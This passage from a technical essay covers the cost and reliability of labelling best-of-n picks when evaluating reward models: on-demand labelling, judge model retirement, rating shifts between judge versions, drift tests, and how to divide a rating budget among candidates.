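The total can never exceed 25,600, because no response needs a second label. The saving lasts much longer for best-of-256. After 256 candidates with independent picks, the builder would still have labelled only 63% of the pool.

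Labelling on demand therefore never needs more labels than labelling everything at the start. But each late label may cost more, since small batches mean recruiting and briefing people again. With ten candidates that share half their selections, labelling on demand stays cheaper until its labels cost 50% more than labels bought in one batch. With ten independent candidates, a 6% surcharge removes the saving.

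Labels collected this way also have narrower uses, because they cover only responses that some candidate rated highly. Their plain average therefore overstates the quality of the pool. Ranking accuracy and the results for small n also require labels on poor responses. A builder who wants these scores can label a random sample of the remaining responses and weight it to represent all of them.

### When the judge disappears

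Labelling on demand works only if the oracle is still available, with the same standards, when the next candidate arrives. Commercial model judges are often retired before then. Luo and colleagues ranked ten reward models and used Claude Sonnet 4 to settle disagreements between them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced the model's retirement on April 14, 2026, and withdrew it from its own platforms on June 15. Anyone adding an eleventh reward model to the ranking may now have to use another judge.

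Chen and colleagues used an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for RETA, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the model's shutdown date as October 23, 2026. They also priced two cheaper judges for the same pool, Claude 3 Sonnet at $61.40 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at $10.00. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down on the same day as GPT-4 Turbo. The stored ratings remain usable, but nobody can add to them through the usual services with any of these three judges.

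Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and acknowledges that researchers then lose access to it for comparative studies. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. It also says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

Sixty days' notice of a judge's retirement is enough time to label the rest of a pool. After four candidates that share half their selections, about 12,500 responses would still lack labels, and labelling them at the price Chen and colleagues paid would cost less than $100. A builder who labels on demand with a commercial judge should therefore reserve enough money to finish the pool when the notice arrives. An open-weight judge avoids the problem, because the builder can store the model along with the labels.

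### How a replacement judge changes the ratings

Old and new versions of a judge can select quite different responses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals, then compared which proposals each version put in its top 30%.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Top-30% selection that changed |
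|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not clearly different from zero | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The judges ran with some randomness, so part of this turnover would probably have occurred without a version change. But the Mistral result is too extreme for randomness to explain. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one.

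Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on about 200 scores before using it, and choosing a remedy based on what has changed. If the scores have shifted but the items are still in the same order, a conversion formula is enough. If the order has changed, the new judge has to rate the old items again. If most items now get the same score, the builder should reject the judge. Re-rating is the expensive case for labelling on demand, because the builder has to buy every earlier label again. In Zhang and Yang's data, a single conversion formula removed less than 8% of the disagreement over individual proposals.

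Even a constant difference between the old and new judges' scores can distort a comparison. The fifth independent candidate in the earlier example needs new labels for 32% of its picks. If the new judge scores them half a point higher than the old one would, that candidate's average rises by 0.16 points, which is as large as the smallest true difference the 100 × 256 design can reliably detect.

Having the new oracle re-rate some old responses can correct for such a shift, but the size of the correction depends on which responses are re-rated. Zhang and Yang's newer Gemma model was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a set of 48 proposals that included hand-picked clean and flawed examples, but only 0.11 stricter on the general pool. A builder should therefore draw the responses to re-rate from the pool. Most should be responses chosen by earlier candidates, because late labels go to responses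 that candidates score highly.

Testing organisations use the same method, called trend scoring, for human-marked exam answers. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes how later raters rescore a set of answers from the first occasion to show whether marking has become stricter or more lenient. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (2023) warns that the choice of answers to rescore can strongly affect the usual measures of agreement.

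Regression to the mean can make raters seem stricter than they were. Suppose ratings in a pool average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and a quarter of their variance is random noise. A response first rated 9 will average 8.25 when rated again, even if the raters haven't changed. A builder who rechecks only the top-rated responses will therefore conclude that the raters have become stricter. Rechecking a random sample of the candidates' picks avoids this, because the candidates don't use the ratings to choose responses.

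If labels arrive continuously, the builder also needs a test that allows repeated checking. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies companies that use a model judge to monitor a chatbot. A falling score could mean that the chatbot has got worse or that the judge has changed. To tell which, the current judge keeps rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. Because the anchors stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

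The test works like a series of bets that the gap has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each new score multiplies it by

1 + λ × (original average gap − new gap)

where earlier results determine the size of the bet, λ, and a second series bets in the opposite direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. An alarm at 40 in either direction therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often the builder looks. On the same kind of data, an ordinary significance test repeated after every score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs without any change. Li's method detected a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all 60 runs.

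In a fixed pool, old responses and their stored ratings can serve as anchors. They show that the new judge differs from the old one, but only human labels can show which is closer to people's preferences.

If twenty candidates arrive one at a time and every batch after the first includes 200 old responses, these checks add 3,800 labels. For candidates that share half their selections, the total rises from 19,700 to 23,500, which leaves little of the saving. For independent candidates, the total is about 29,300, more than labelling the whole pool at once would require.

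### What the label count leaves out

With a complete pool, an outside developer can download the labels and test a reward model privately, without access to the oracle. Results are available as soon as the model has scored the responses, so the developer can test a new version every day. With labelling on demand, each test has to wait for the oracle, and the developer has to show someone else which responses the model picked.

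A nearly complete pool doesn't solve this. After ten independent candidates, 5.6% of an eleventh candidate's picks would still have no label. If those missing ratings could be anything from 1 to 10, the candidate's average could vary by half a point. Search-benchmark researchers call missing labels "judgment holes", and *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) estimates a benchmark's reusability from the number of holes a new system encounters. A model judge could fill the holes, an approach that *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (2024) examines for search, but the judge's ratings would need the same overlap checks as any other late labels.

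Money matters less when the oracle is a model. At the prices Li gives, one call to a strong judge costs about 0.16 cents, so rating all 25,600 responses once would cost about $40. Saving part of that hardly justifies delaying every test. With human labels at 60 cents each, labelling the top quarter of the pool costs $3,840 per candidate, and labelling on demand can save thousands of dollars.

The label count also doesn't reflect changes in use. A stored pool may be cheaper per candidate, but fresh labels can cover last month's prompts or the language model the team is about to release.

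### A budget for twenty candidates

Suppose a team expects to test twenty reward models over a year and will use the winner for best-of-8. It can afford 25,600 ratings, each at the same price, and rates each response once. The variances and the overlap between candidates are the same as before. The team could divide the budget as follows.

| Part | Ratings | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pool | 19,200 | 600 prompts with 32 responses each, for screening all twenty |
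| Finalists | 3,200 | New prompts on which the finalists pick different responses |
| Reserve | 3,200 | 200 overlap ratings if the oracle changes, and about 90 replacement prompts |

To screen the candidates, the team has each one score the stored pool. The standard error of a best-of-8 comparison is about 0.037 points, so the team can reliably detect a difference of about 0.10 points. The team shouldn't simply choose the top scorer, because even if all twenty candidates were equally good, the highest score would be about 0.05 points above the average by chance.

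In the final, the best two candidates each choose from eight new responses to each new prompt, written by the language model that the team will use. The oracle rates the two picks only when they differ, which happens on about half the prompts. Each prompt therefore needs one rating on average, and the team can cover 3,200 prompts. The standard error is again about 0.037, with a sixth as many ratings as the stored pool. Using new prompts also removes the advantage that the leader gained by chance in the screening. With three finalists, the average rises to 1.5 ratings per prompt and the smallest detectable difference to about 0.12 points.

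The team keeps these ratings in reserve until the oracle changes or the prompts become outdated. If neither happens by the end of the year, it can use them for the final.

A team that can wait for results and keep the same judge could label on demand instead, and would probably need fewer ratings. The stored pool is worth the extra ratings if developers want to test many unfinished versions between the twenty official candidates.

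With only two candidates, the team should collect fresh ratings rather than build a stored pool. About 3,340 fresh ratings on the prompts where the candidates disagree would be enough to detect a difference of 0.10 points, whereas a stored pool with 32 responses per prompt would need about 20,600 ratings. If the team paid separately for each candidate's picks at that precision, the stored pool would become cheaper at the seventh candidate.

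With two hundred candidates, a pool of 25,600 ratings needs only 128 ratings per candidate. Comparing every pair of candidates on their ten largest disagreements, as Luo and colleagues do, would take 199,000 comparisons, and would already take more than 25,600 with 73 candidates. The team should still put fewer ratings into the pool and more into the later stages, because with two hundred candidates the leader's advantage from chance grows to about 0.07 points and so many tests will make the public labels less useful sooner. For example, the pool could get 16,000 ratings, and the final and the reserve 4,800 each. The smaller pool can still detect a difference of about 0.11 points, and the larger final can separate three finalists that differ by 0.10.

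A team that can't predict the number of candidates can start by labelling on demand. It should label the rest of the pool when outsiders ask to use it, when waiting for labels starts to delay development, or when the judge's owner announces a date for retiring the judge.
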